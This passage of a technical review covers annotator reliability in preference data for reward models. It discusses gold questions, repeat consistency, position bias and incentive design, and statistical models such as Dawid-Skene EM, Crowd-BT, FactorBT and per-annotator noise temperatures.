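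The number of questions needed depends on their difficulty. Telling γ = 2 from γ = 0.5 at the same error rates takes about 14 questions with a utility gap of 1. It takes about 1,100 with a gap of 0.1, because both annotators are nearly guessing, and about 240 with a gap of 10, because even the less precise annotator is right 99.3% of the time. Very easy gold questions catch annotators who click at random, but they are a poor measure of precision among annotators who read them. The most useful questions have an answer that is certain but takes some work to see, such as a factual error that an expert has confirmed.

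Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions whose answers are certain and that look like the ordinary work. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of their six datasets, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the labels for the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. This method favors easy pairs, and without the expert check it would carry over any errors the reward model had learned.

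They tried the method on 90 annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific, each of whom judged which response was safer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and annotators earned a bonus worth half the base pay only if they got both right. Half of the annotators saw gold questions that looked ordinary, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction stating which response to select.

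| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types of question separated more accurate annotators from less accurate ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking questions do this better, since the difference was 11 points, compared with 7 for the other type. But each group had only 45 people, and the standard error of that comparison is at least 5 points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

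Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. For ratings of text quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) collected three expert ratings per item and accepted any score between the lowest and the highest. A wide range makes this test easy to pass. For completeness, 87% of the ratings counted as accurate, but their correlation with the experts' average was only 0.47.

### Repeating comparisons to the same annotator

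Showing an annotator the same pair twice requires neither a known answer nor a second annotator. If the annotator picks the better response with probability p each time, independently, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a pair with a gap of 1, they match 79% of the time at γ = 2 and 53% at γ = 0.5.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of consistency. The first three in the table are each the share of items on which an annotator gives the same answer twice, and the last is a correlation between answers to related items.

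| Consistency | What differs between the two questions | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | Guessing, or no real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference formed on the spot |
| Order | Which response comes first | Low effort or a habit of favoring one position |
| Cross-item | The items, which concern the same value | No coherent position on that value |

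For numerical ratings, two scores count as matching if they differ by less than some threshold. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

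Repeated pairwise choices are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This is consistent with close calls being noisier, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Someone who picks the better response 80% of the time would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time. Comparing the participants to such a person is rough, because they could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change.

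Scores for individuals are very uncertain when they are based on few repeats. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) gives every participant the same 20 repeated scenarios, so nobody looks inconsistent just because their repeats were harder. But a consistency rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large for ranking people.

Checking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, also measures consistency without showing the same pair twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) builds a measure on this idea. Checking for cycles is a weak test because an annotator who picks at random and cannot declare ties still avoids a cycle in 75% of triples.

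An annotator can be perfectly consistent and still make wrong choices, for example by always picking the longer response, or by misreading the instructions and marking the worse one every time. Consistent annotators can also disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, but agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement.

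Dropping inconsistent annotators can also change which verdict the labels support. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### Random assignment and response order

Random assignment gives all annotators the same mix of easy and hard pairs on average, which makes their accuracy rates comparable. If some work has to go to specialists, the developer can still give everyone a small random share of all pairs. But random assignment does not identify the hard pairs, and an annotator who judges only a few dozen may still get an unusual mix.

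Response order matters because annotators may favor a position. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey researchers have long known of such effects in people, finds them in language models too, and recommends randomizing the order. If an annotator has a bias b toward the first position, the log-odds of choosing response a are γΔ + b when it comes first and γΔ − b when it comes second. The average of the two is γΔ, and half their difference is b. Randomizing the order keeps the bias from favoring either response overall, but the bias still adds noise to the labels. With γΔ = 1 and b = 1, the annotator picks the better response 69% of the time, compared with 73% without the bias.

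To measure position bias, the developer has to show some pairs in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four model judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. With human annotators, it helps to repeat some pairs in the original order and others in reverse, because if every repeat is reversed, the developer can't tell position bias from ordinary changes of mind.

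Individual biases can cancel out in a pool's totals. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. Response A won 9,107 times and response B 9,392 times, so voters as a group hardly favored either position. Some voters could still have favored A and others B, which only a breakdown by annotator would show.

### Monitoring and pay

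*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of monitoring an annotator: having an expert label some of the same pairs, and showing the annotator some pairs more than once. In its model, the annotator judges a share q of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This corresponds to an honesty parameter of η = (1 + q)/2, although the paper writes q as η.

Checking annotators against an expert works poorly on close calls. Suppose that a careful annotator and an expert would each choose a given response 70% of the time. They agree on 58% of pairs if the annotator is always careful (q = 1), and on 56.4% if q = 0.8. Detecting this drop with the error rates used for gold questions takes about 5,900 checked labels. If each would choose that response 95% of the time, about 100 are enough. For four real datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many checked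 labels even the best possible test would need. It needed 100 to 500 per annotator on three of them, and far fewer on the fourth, which had clearer pairs.

The number of repeats needed to detect the same drop in q depends on how often careful annotators change their answers. If they do so 5% of the time, about 53 repeats are enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues consider such stability natural and therefore favor repeats. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* failed to repeat their choice 32% of the time. If careful annotators change their answers that often on such pairs, the test needs about 1,060 repeats.

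Monitoring can also change how annotators work, especially if their pay depends on it. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a bonus for passing a test and find that rational annotators lower their effort toward the pass mark as the number of gold questions grows. A longer test measures effort more accurately, so annotators need less of a safety margin to be fairly sure of the bonus. The developer should therefore set the pass mark at the quality it wants. With too few gold questions, annotators may be able to game the test, and Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

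Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this bonus with pay that rises with every check the annotator passes. They measure the developer's loss relative to a developer who can observe quality directly. When the number of checks n is large, this loss shrinks like 1/n with proportional pay, but only like 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus. Going from 100 to 400 checks thus cuts the loss to about 25% of what it was with proportional pay, and to about 44% with the bonus.

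These results assume rational, risk-averse annotators. The Prolific experiment does not test the results, since every annotator was monitored and offered the same bonus. It shows that gold questions can identify careful annotators, but not that monitoring makes people more careful. Paying for consistency is also risky, because an annotator could earn the full reward with almost no effort by always choosing the longer response.

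### Agreement in preference datasets

Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in early projects such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. If everyone was equally accurate and all pairs were equally hard, then each person picked the better response 76% to 87% of the time.

More recent figures come from *TaP* (2025), *SocialArena* (2026), *Diverging Preferences* (2024), *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and *HelpSteer2*. Several use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences on a rating scale more than small ones.

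| Data | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 preference samples | *TaP* | Almost 80% between people |
| Three annotators, four possible labels | *SocialArena* | All three agree on 39% of items, two on 53% |
| MultiPref preferences | *Diverging Preferences* | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | *Diverging Preferences* | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness ratings | *HelpSteer2* | Weighted kappa 0.465, or 0.706 after filtering |
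| HelpSteer3 preferences | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Weighted kappa 0.890 |

These figures are hard to compare, partly because filtering raises agreement. HelpSteer2 removed annotators considered unreliable and, for each sample, kept the three annotations, out of up to five, that agreed most. This creates agreement even when the labels are pure noise. If five people choose between two responses at random, at least three always pick the same one, so the three most similar labels are always unanimous. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 must come from the selection. Judging how reliable annotators are requires the figure before filtering.

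In *TaP*, language models acting as judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. This agreement may also overstate their accuracy, because models with similar training can make the same errors.

An average agreement rate also cannot show how much annotators differ. If everyone is right 80% of the time, two randomly chosen annotators agree on 68% of pairs. If half of them are right 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the average agreement rate is still 68%. The developer can tell these cases apart if the data identifies who gave each label and annotators label some of the same pairs. In the mixed pool, two of the better annotators agree 91% of the time, and two of the worse ones only 55%.

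## Estimating how often each annotator reports the wrong preference

If annotators label some of the same pairs and the data record who gave each label, an analyst can estimate how often each annotator is wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for medicine, to estimate individual observers' error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. They assign each item a hidden true label and each annotator a matrix of error rates, and estimate both together.

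### The Dawid-Skene model

For preference data, the hidden label states which of the two displayed responses is better. Each annotator k has two rates of correct answers, a_k and b_k:

| | Annotator chooses the first | Annotator chooses the second |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | a_k | 1 − a_k |
| Second response is better | 1 − b_k | b_k |

The model also includes π, the share of pairs in which the first response is better. π is about half if the developer randomizes the order of the responses.

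The analyst could find the error rates by counting if the true labels were known, and could use Bayes' rule to find the probable true labels if the error rates were known. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Let q_i be the probability that the first response in pair i is better.

1. Start from the majority vote. Set q_i to 1 if most annotators chose the first response and to 0 if most chose the second.
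2. Update the error rates. For a_k, add up q_i over the pairs where annotator k chose the first response, and divide by the sum of q_i over all of k's pairs. For b_k, do the same with 1 − q_i and the pairs where k chose the second response. Set π to the average q_i.
3. Update the true labels. The odds q_i/(1 − q_i) equal π/(1 − π), times a_k/(1 − b_k) for every annotator who chose the first response, times (1 − a_k)/b_k for every annotator who chose the second.
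4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators label the same 1,000 pairs, and that they are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time in both positions. On average, all three agree on 450 pairs, the best annotator stands alone on 130, and each of the others stands alone on 210. With a single accuracy per annotator, EM gives these estimates:

| Round | Best annotator | Each of the others |
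|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| True value | 90.0% | 70.0% |

EM takes more than 30 rounds to come within half a percentage point of the true values. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and a round never lowers the likelihood. However, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the likelihood is not concave, so EM can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

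The gain over majority voting comes from the 130 pairs on which the best annotator disagrees with the other two. Majority voting uses the other two annotators' label, although the best annotator is right on 62% of these pairs. EM estimates the probability that the best annotator is right at 32% in the first round and above 50% by the eighth.

### How much each vote counts

When an annotator has the same accuracy p in both positions, step 3 adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the response they chose. An annotator who is right 90% of the time adds 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.41. Five of the weaker annotators together add 2.03, so if all five disagree with the better one, the better annotator's choice is still more likely to be right, with a probability of 54%, but if six disagree, theirs is more likely to be right.

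The two separate rates also capture a bias toward one position. Suppose an annotator is right 90% of the time when the first response is better but only 60% of the time when the second is. Choosing the first response then multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while choosing the second multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so a choice that goes against the annotator's habit counts for more. If an annotator always chooses the first response, a_k = 1 and b_k = 0, and each vote leaves the odds unchanged.

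Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the model to preference labels with a third option, a tie. An annotator who avoids committing then has high rates in the tie column. The model gives an annotator the same error rates on every pair, so someone who receives mostly close calls will get a lower score, as they would with a raw agreement rate. Huang and colleagues argue that joint estimation keeps the scores fair to such annotators, but the model doesn't ensure this.

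### Why the model needs several labels per pair

With one label per pair and random order, every annotator chooses the first response about half the time, whatever their accuracy, so the labels carry no information about it. Two annotators who share pairs have an agreement rate, but it depends only on the product (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and many combinations of accuracies give the same product. Three annotators are enough if every two of them share some pairs. Write c₁₂ for twice the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, minus 1. Then

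(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

In the example, the best annotator agrees with each of the others on 66% of pairs, and the others agree with each other on 58%. This gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32/0.16 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 90%. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) divides annotators into three groups and uses them to find a good starting point for EM.

Language-model data often have no repeated labels for the same pair. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes this problem for preferences collected from ordinary users, and its method instead uses a known asymmetry between the two models that wrote the responses.

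### Crowd-BT: linking pairs through scores

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds an honesty parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. Each item i has a score s_i, and annotator k prefers i to j with probability

η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i).

Annotator k forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, reports it with probability η_k, and otherwise reports the opposite. η_k therefore differs from accuracy. An annotator with η_k = 1 still picks the lower-scoring response 27% of the time when the score gap is 1, because the preference itself is noisy on close pairs.

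The formula is easier to read when rearranged as

1/2 + (2η_k − 1)(σ(s_i − s_j) − 1/2).

Misreporting multiplies the preference probability's distance from 0.5 by 2η_k − 1. When η_k = 0.5, this factor is zero and the annotator's labels don't affect the fit. When η_k is below 0.5, the factor is negative, so the fit uses the annotator's labels in reverse. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which is equivalent to setting η_k = 0.95 for every annotator.

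Item scores make it possible to test an annotator's label on a pair that nobody else compared. For example, if other people's labels place A above B and B above C, we can test whether the annotator places A above C. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels on 100 items from 100 annotators whose average η was 0.67, and varied how many annotators judged each pair. Accuracy is the share of item pairs in the right order.

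| Design | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one label each | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.5% | 79.3% |

For a fixed number of labels, labeling new pairs helped more than relabeling old ones. Estimated and true honesty correlated at 0.95 or higher in every design. But the simulation favors Crowd-BT because annotators flipped their answers at the same rate no matter how close the items were.

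The gains are smaller on real data. In Chen and colleagues' main test, 624 annotators judged which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of text pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference on this dataset (70.0% and 68.0%), but almost none on 250,249 comparisons of which of two faces was older (79.2% and 79.0%). The face data's collectors had already removed annotators who failed easy gold questions.

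Crowd-BT also needs regularization. If one group of items wins every comparison with another, moving the groups further apart always raises the likelihood, and the scores have no finite solution. Chen and colleagues add a virtual item with score s₀, and suppose that a perfect annotator compared it twice with every real item, with one win and one loss. This adds

ν Σ_i [log σ(s₀ − s_i) + log σ(s_i − s₀)]

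to the log-likelihood, where ν is the weight of these imaginary comparisons. The term pulls every score toward s₀. It helps most when the data contain few distinct pairs.

### Training honesty alongside a neural reward model

In much language-model data, each prompt has two responses and one label, and neither response appears anywhere else. Separate scores for each response could then fit every label perfectly with everyone's η at 1. A neural reward model restores the links between pairs because it scores all responses with the same weights. The developer replaces the usual loss with

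−log[η_k σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_l − r_w)],

and adds one trainable number per annotator. To keep η_k between 0 and 1, *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing emotions, trains an unconstrained number ξ_k and sets η_k = σ(ξ_k). It also places a Beta prior on η_k for annotators with few labels. In Crowd-BT, the starting value should be above 0.5, because at exactly 0.5 the labels have no effect on the reward.

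Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, train the same likelihood with EM, and apply it directly to the policy in DPO and similar methods. Let p be the current model's probability for the choice the annotator made. The probability that the annotator reported their preference honestly is

w = η_k p/(η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)).

The model then trains on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, and η_k becomes the average of w over the annotator's labels. To avoid a pass through the whole dataset after each update, Cao and colleagues keep a moving average of w and update it from the current batch.

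| Model's probability for the label | w, if η = 0.8 | Pull on the reward gap | Pull under the usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Under the usual loss, the labels that most contradict the model's scores produce the largest gradients with respect to the gap between the two scores. Under this loss, those labels have almost no effect, so a few absurd labels from annotators who click at random no longer limit how large the reward gaps can grow.

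Cao and colleagues prove that the updates recover each annotator's true η if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the data are unlimited. Large networks can violate the calibration condition by memorizing their training labels. If the model gives every training label a probability of 99%, w is always close to 1 and every annotator appears reliable. Computing w with a model that was not trained on those labels avoids this problem. In experiments with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, by up to 7.0 percentage points. These gains show that the reweighting can help, but not that the estimates of η were accurate.

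### When the estimates go wrong

Reversing the sign of every score and replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k leaves every probability in Crowd-BT unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are honest or most report the opposite of their preference. The virtual item doesn't help, because its wins and losses are symmetric, so the starting point determines which solution the algorithm finds. Chen and colleagues tested two starting points, η = 1 for everyone and each annotator's accuracy on five gold pairs, using 10 labels on each of 400 pairs.

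| Average true η | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When η averaged 0.33, starting the estimation from η = 1 produced an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A whole pool is unlikely to be this inaccurate, but a single team could be if it misread its instructions. If that team shares no pairs or features with anyone else, the ranking estimated from its data can reverse independently of the rest.

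Annotators with few labels are a more common problem. Suppose the scores are already known and an annotator with η = 0.8 labels 20 pairs. The standard error of the estimated η is 0.09 if the score gaps are very large, but 0.23 if they are all 1, which is too large to tell this annotator from someone clicking at random. In the reading-difficulty data, annotators gave about 20 labels each, and Crowd-BT rated roughly half of them as perfect. These ratings are more likely due to sparse data than to perfect annotators. Shejole and colleagues also found in simulations that Crowd-BT's rankings got worse as they spread 25,000 comparisons over more annotators, from 50 labels each to about three.

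Shared mistakes are harder to detect. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* identifies the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model as independence, meaning that, given the true label, one annotator's error makes another's no more likely. Suppose three language models with similar training give identical labels and are right 70% of the time, while two people are right 85% of the time and make independent errors. Because the language models always agree with each other, fitting the Dawid-Skene model gives them an estimated accuracy of 100%. The people agree with them on only 64% of pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 64%. More labels of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

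Gold questions answered by experts guard against both reversal and shared mistakes. In EM, the analyst fixes q_i at 0 or 1 for those pairs. Where no expert is available, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have labeled with at least 90% agreement. Such pairs can determine the direction of the scores if most annotators are honest, but they can still contain mistakes that annotators share.

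### Two extensions

Crowd-BT treats an annotator who always clicks on the left as random and discards their labels, including any that they gave with care. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* proposes FactorBT, which models the habit instead. With probability h_k, annotator k follows the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise the choice depends only on irrelevant features, such as screen position:

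h_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − h_k) σ(b_k x).

Here x is 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_k is the strength of the annotator's bias toward the left. The full model allows several such features.

In a simulation with 4,000 labels from 100 annotators, the estimated item scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, and the estimates of the annotator parameter behind h_k had a correlation of 0.81. The paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which would be no better than chance and is hard to reconcile with the 0.92 correlation. On the reading-difficulty data, the researchers added simulated annotators who always chose the left passage, up to the number of real annotators. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. FactorBT was also the most accurate method without the simulated annotators, but Shejole and colleagues later found it slightly less accurate than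 Crowd-BT on this dataset (69.5% versus 70.0%).

Another test used 2,500 comparisons of search results from Google and the Russian company Yandex, with one engine answering a deliberately altered query. Half of the added annotators always chose the left side, and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both still identified the better results, but Crowd-BT, which doesn't model biases, looked more stable. FactorBT is therefore a reasonable choice when a known position bias dominates, but there is only weak evidence that it is better in general.

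*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* defines rater quality q_k as the chance of following the Bradley-Terry model rather than tossing a coin. The model is therefore Crowd-BT with q_k = 2η_k − 1. Because q_k cannot be negative, η_k cannot fall below 0.5, which rules out the reversed solution. However, if an annotator consistently marks the worse response, the model can only discard their labels, whereas Crowd-BT could reverse them. A Beta(10, 2) prior on q_k has the effect of ten additional labels, nine of which followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a few odd labels cannot move an annotator's estimate very far.

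In the paper's own dataset, 112 raters each gave about 36 labels, choosing which of two compressed images looked more like the original. Some had passed tests of their color vision, contrast sensitivity and display. The researchers resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method ranked the same compression model first as an official leaderboard.

| Raters | Bayesian Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | With rater quality |
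|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modeling rater quality made little difference among screened raters but a large difference among unscreened ones. In the paper's sensitivity checks, however, a stronger prior on the item scores let plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry find the top item at least 99.5% of the time on the full set, though it slightly reduced agreement with the rest of the leaderboard. Much of the apparent advantage in finding the top item therefore depends on the choice of prior. A company that sells this kind of evaluation funded the study and employed two of the three researchers.

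Among the unscreened raters, estimated quality also correlated with agreement with the final ranking (0.72). A careful rater whose judgments were correct but differed from the consensus would receive a low score here, as in the Dawid-Skene model.

### Telling flips from temperature noise

Flipping and temperature noise make almost the same predictions for close pairs but very different ones for obvious pairs. The table compares an annotator with η = 0.8 and γ = 1 to one who never flips but has γ = 0.6.

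| Utility gap | Correct with η = 0.8 | Correct with γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 80.0% | 99.2% |

For small reward gaps, flipping has the same effect as multiplying the precision by 2η − 1, which is 0.6 here. As the gap grows, errors caused by temperature disappear, but the flipping annotator still errs 20% of the time.

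The developer can therefore use easy gold questions to tell the two apart. If the developer asks 15 questions with a gap of 8 and flags anyone who gets two or more wrong, this will flag 83% of annotators with η = 0.8 and fewer than 1% of those with γ = 0.6. With a gap of 1, the developer would need about 29,000 questions to separate them with 80% power and a 5% error rate.

This test cannot distinguish an annotator who reverses 20% of their answers from one who answers 40% of comparisons by coin toss. The difference matters for retraining the annotator but not for fitting the reward.

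An analyst who uses the wrong model can misjudge an annotator's accuracy. For example, fitting a temperature to the flipping annotator's answers at a gap of 8 gives an estimated precision of log(0.8/0.2)/8 = 0.17. This predicts 54% accuracy at a gap of 1, where the annotator is actually right 64% of the time.

Many annotators probably both flip some labels and judge close pairs noisily, so they choose the better response with probability 1/2 + (2η − 1)(σ(γΔ) − 1/2), where η is the probability of reporting the preference unflipped and γ is sensitivity to the reward gap Δ. Accuracy on very easy questions is approximately η, which makes it possible to solve for γ using accuracy on harder ones. If an annotator gets 90% of the very easy questions right and 65% of those with a gap of 1, then η is about 0.9 and γ is about 0.79. An analyst who ignored the flips would estimate γ as 0.62.

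## Fitting a noise temperature for each annotator

For annotators who misjudge close calls but rarely flip their answers, a developer can keep one reward r for everyone and give annotator k their own precision, γ_k = 1/τ_k:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(r_i − r_j)).

To train a reward model this way, a developer replaces the usual loss with −log σ(γ_k(r_w − r_l)) and learns one extra number per annotator, α_k = log γ_k, so that γ_k stays positive. Xu and colleagues, who apply this method to language models acting as judges, prefer it to Crowd-BT's flips because such judges rarely act adversarially but vary in how well they detect small differences in quality.

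### What precision does to the gradients

Let y be 1 if the annotator picks response i and 0 if they pick j, and let p be the model's probability that they pick i. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to γ_k(r_i − r_j) is y − p, so the chain rule gives

∂/∂r_i = γ_k(y − p),
∂/∂r_j = −γ_k(y − p),
∂/∂α_k = γ_k(r_i − r_j)(y − p).

Precision appears twice in each of the first two gradients. As a multiplier, it gives a precise annotator's labels more influence on the scores. Inside p, it sets the log-odds that the model predicts for that annotator's choices. For a gap of 1, the model predicts that annotators with γ = 2 and γ = 0.5 will pick the better response 88% and 62% of the time, respectively. If they do, each annotator's gradients average to zero at a gap of 1, so the same gap fits both annotators. If the first annotator picks the worse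 response, the label's gradient lowers the gap with a magnitude of 1.76, compared with 0.31 for the same label from the second annotator.

The third gradient adjusts the annotator's precision. It is positive when the annotator picks the higher-scoring response and negative otherwise. It is proportional to the gap between the two scores, so an error on an obvious pair lowers the precision much more than an error on a close one.

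The information that one label carries about the gap is γ_k² p(1 − p):

| Gap | Information at γ = 2 | Information at γ = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.062 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.059 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

On close pairs, a label from an annotator who is four times as precise is 16 times as informative. On a pair with a gap of 4, the less precise annotator's label is about 20 times as informative as the precise annotator's. The precise annotator almost never makes a mistake on such a pair, so their labels confirm the order but provide little information about the size of the gap.

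Weighting each annotator's loss does not have the same effect, because a loss weight changes how much the annotator's labels influence the fit but not their expected log-odds. In the earlier routing example, annotators with γ = 0.4 judged all the pairs that differed in accuracy, and annotators with γ = 1.5 judged all the pairs that differed in style. Each fitted reward weight depends on only one group's labels, so reweighting the groups' losses would leave the wrong values of 0.8 and 1.5 unchanged. Rescaling each annotator's predictions after a pooled fit would not change them either. If the developer knew the two precisions, the likelihood above would recover the true reward weights of 2 and 1.

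### What the labels can determine

In practice, the precisions have to be estimated from the same labels as the scores. Xu and colleagues prove that the data determine the scores up to shift and scale, and the precisions up to one common factor. If two sets of scores and precisions give the same probability for every pair and every judge, then the second set of scores equals a times the first plus a constant b, and the second set of precisions equals the first divided by a.

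The proof relies on the logistic function being strictly increasing, so equal probabilities imply equal products γ_k(r_i − r_j). One judge's labels alone would allow any rescaling of the scores, with the inverse change in that judge's precision. But all judges share the same scores, so the factor must be the same for all of them. The theorem requires at least two responses with different scores, since otherwise every judge would choose either response with probability 1/2, whatever their precision.

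Xu and colleagues choose one solution by making the scores and the log precisions each sum to zero, so the precisions have a geometric mean of 1. They subtract the two averages after every training update. They also require every γ_k to be positive, which rules out reversing all the scores.

Under this convention, a precision of 2 is twice the pool's geometric mean. Xu and colleagues studied a pool of eight judges in which the weakest had a precision of 0.046. Removing that judge would divide the other seven precisions by about 1.55 and multiply all the scores by 1.55, even if the remaining judges behaved the same way. Precisions from different pools are therefore not comparable, and a developer who drops an annotator and refits the reward should retune the KL coefficient.

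The theorem also assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair. The routing example violates this assumption, so its labels determine only two products: accuracy's weight times the first group's precision (0.8), and style's weight times the second group's precision (1.5). Any pair of weights fits the labels equally well if the precisions are chosen to match, so giving each annotator a temperature would not correct the reward.

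Annotators need to judge some of the same reward gaps, not just some of the same responses. If one annotator compares only A with B and another compares only B with C, the comparisons link all three responses, but a large gap judged by an unreliable annotator looks the same in the data as a small gap judged by a reliable one.

Even a small overlap helps a lot. In the routing example, suppose each group labels 1,000 pairs, including 50 of the kind normally sent to the other group. Fitting separate precisions would then estimate the ratio of accuracy's weight to style's at around the true value of 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.1. A pooled fit to the same labels would still give style the larger weight (1.43 against 0.86).

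Xu and colleagues ranked 45 language models from a fixed number of comparisons, varying how many of the 990 possible model pairs those comparisons covered. With 4% of pairs covered, just enough to link all the models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the full design. With 9% or more, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.91.

### Predicting precision from annotator characteristics

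The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* does not give each person a separate precision. It predicts precision from a person's characteristics x, such as age and education:

γ(x) = ψ_0(x) + c·ψ(x).

Here ψ_0 and ψ are fixed functions of the characteristics, and c is a list of coefficients to learn. The reward is also linear, r = θ·φ, where φ is a list of features from a pretrained language model and θ is the list of their weights.

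With the precisions fixed, the loss is an ordinary logistic regression loss on feature differences, each multiplied by a known precision. It is therefore convex in θ, so any local minimum is also global. With the rewards fixed, the loss is convex in c for the same reason. It is not convex in θ and c together, because precision and reward multiply each other.

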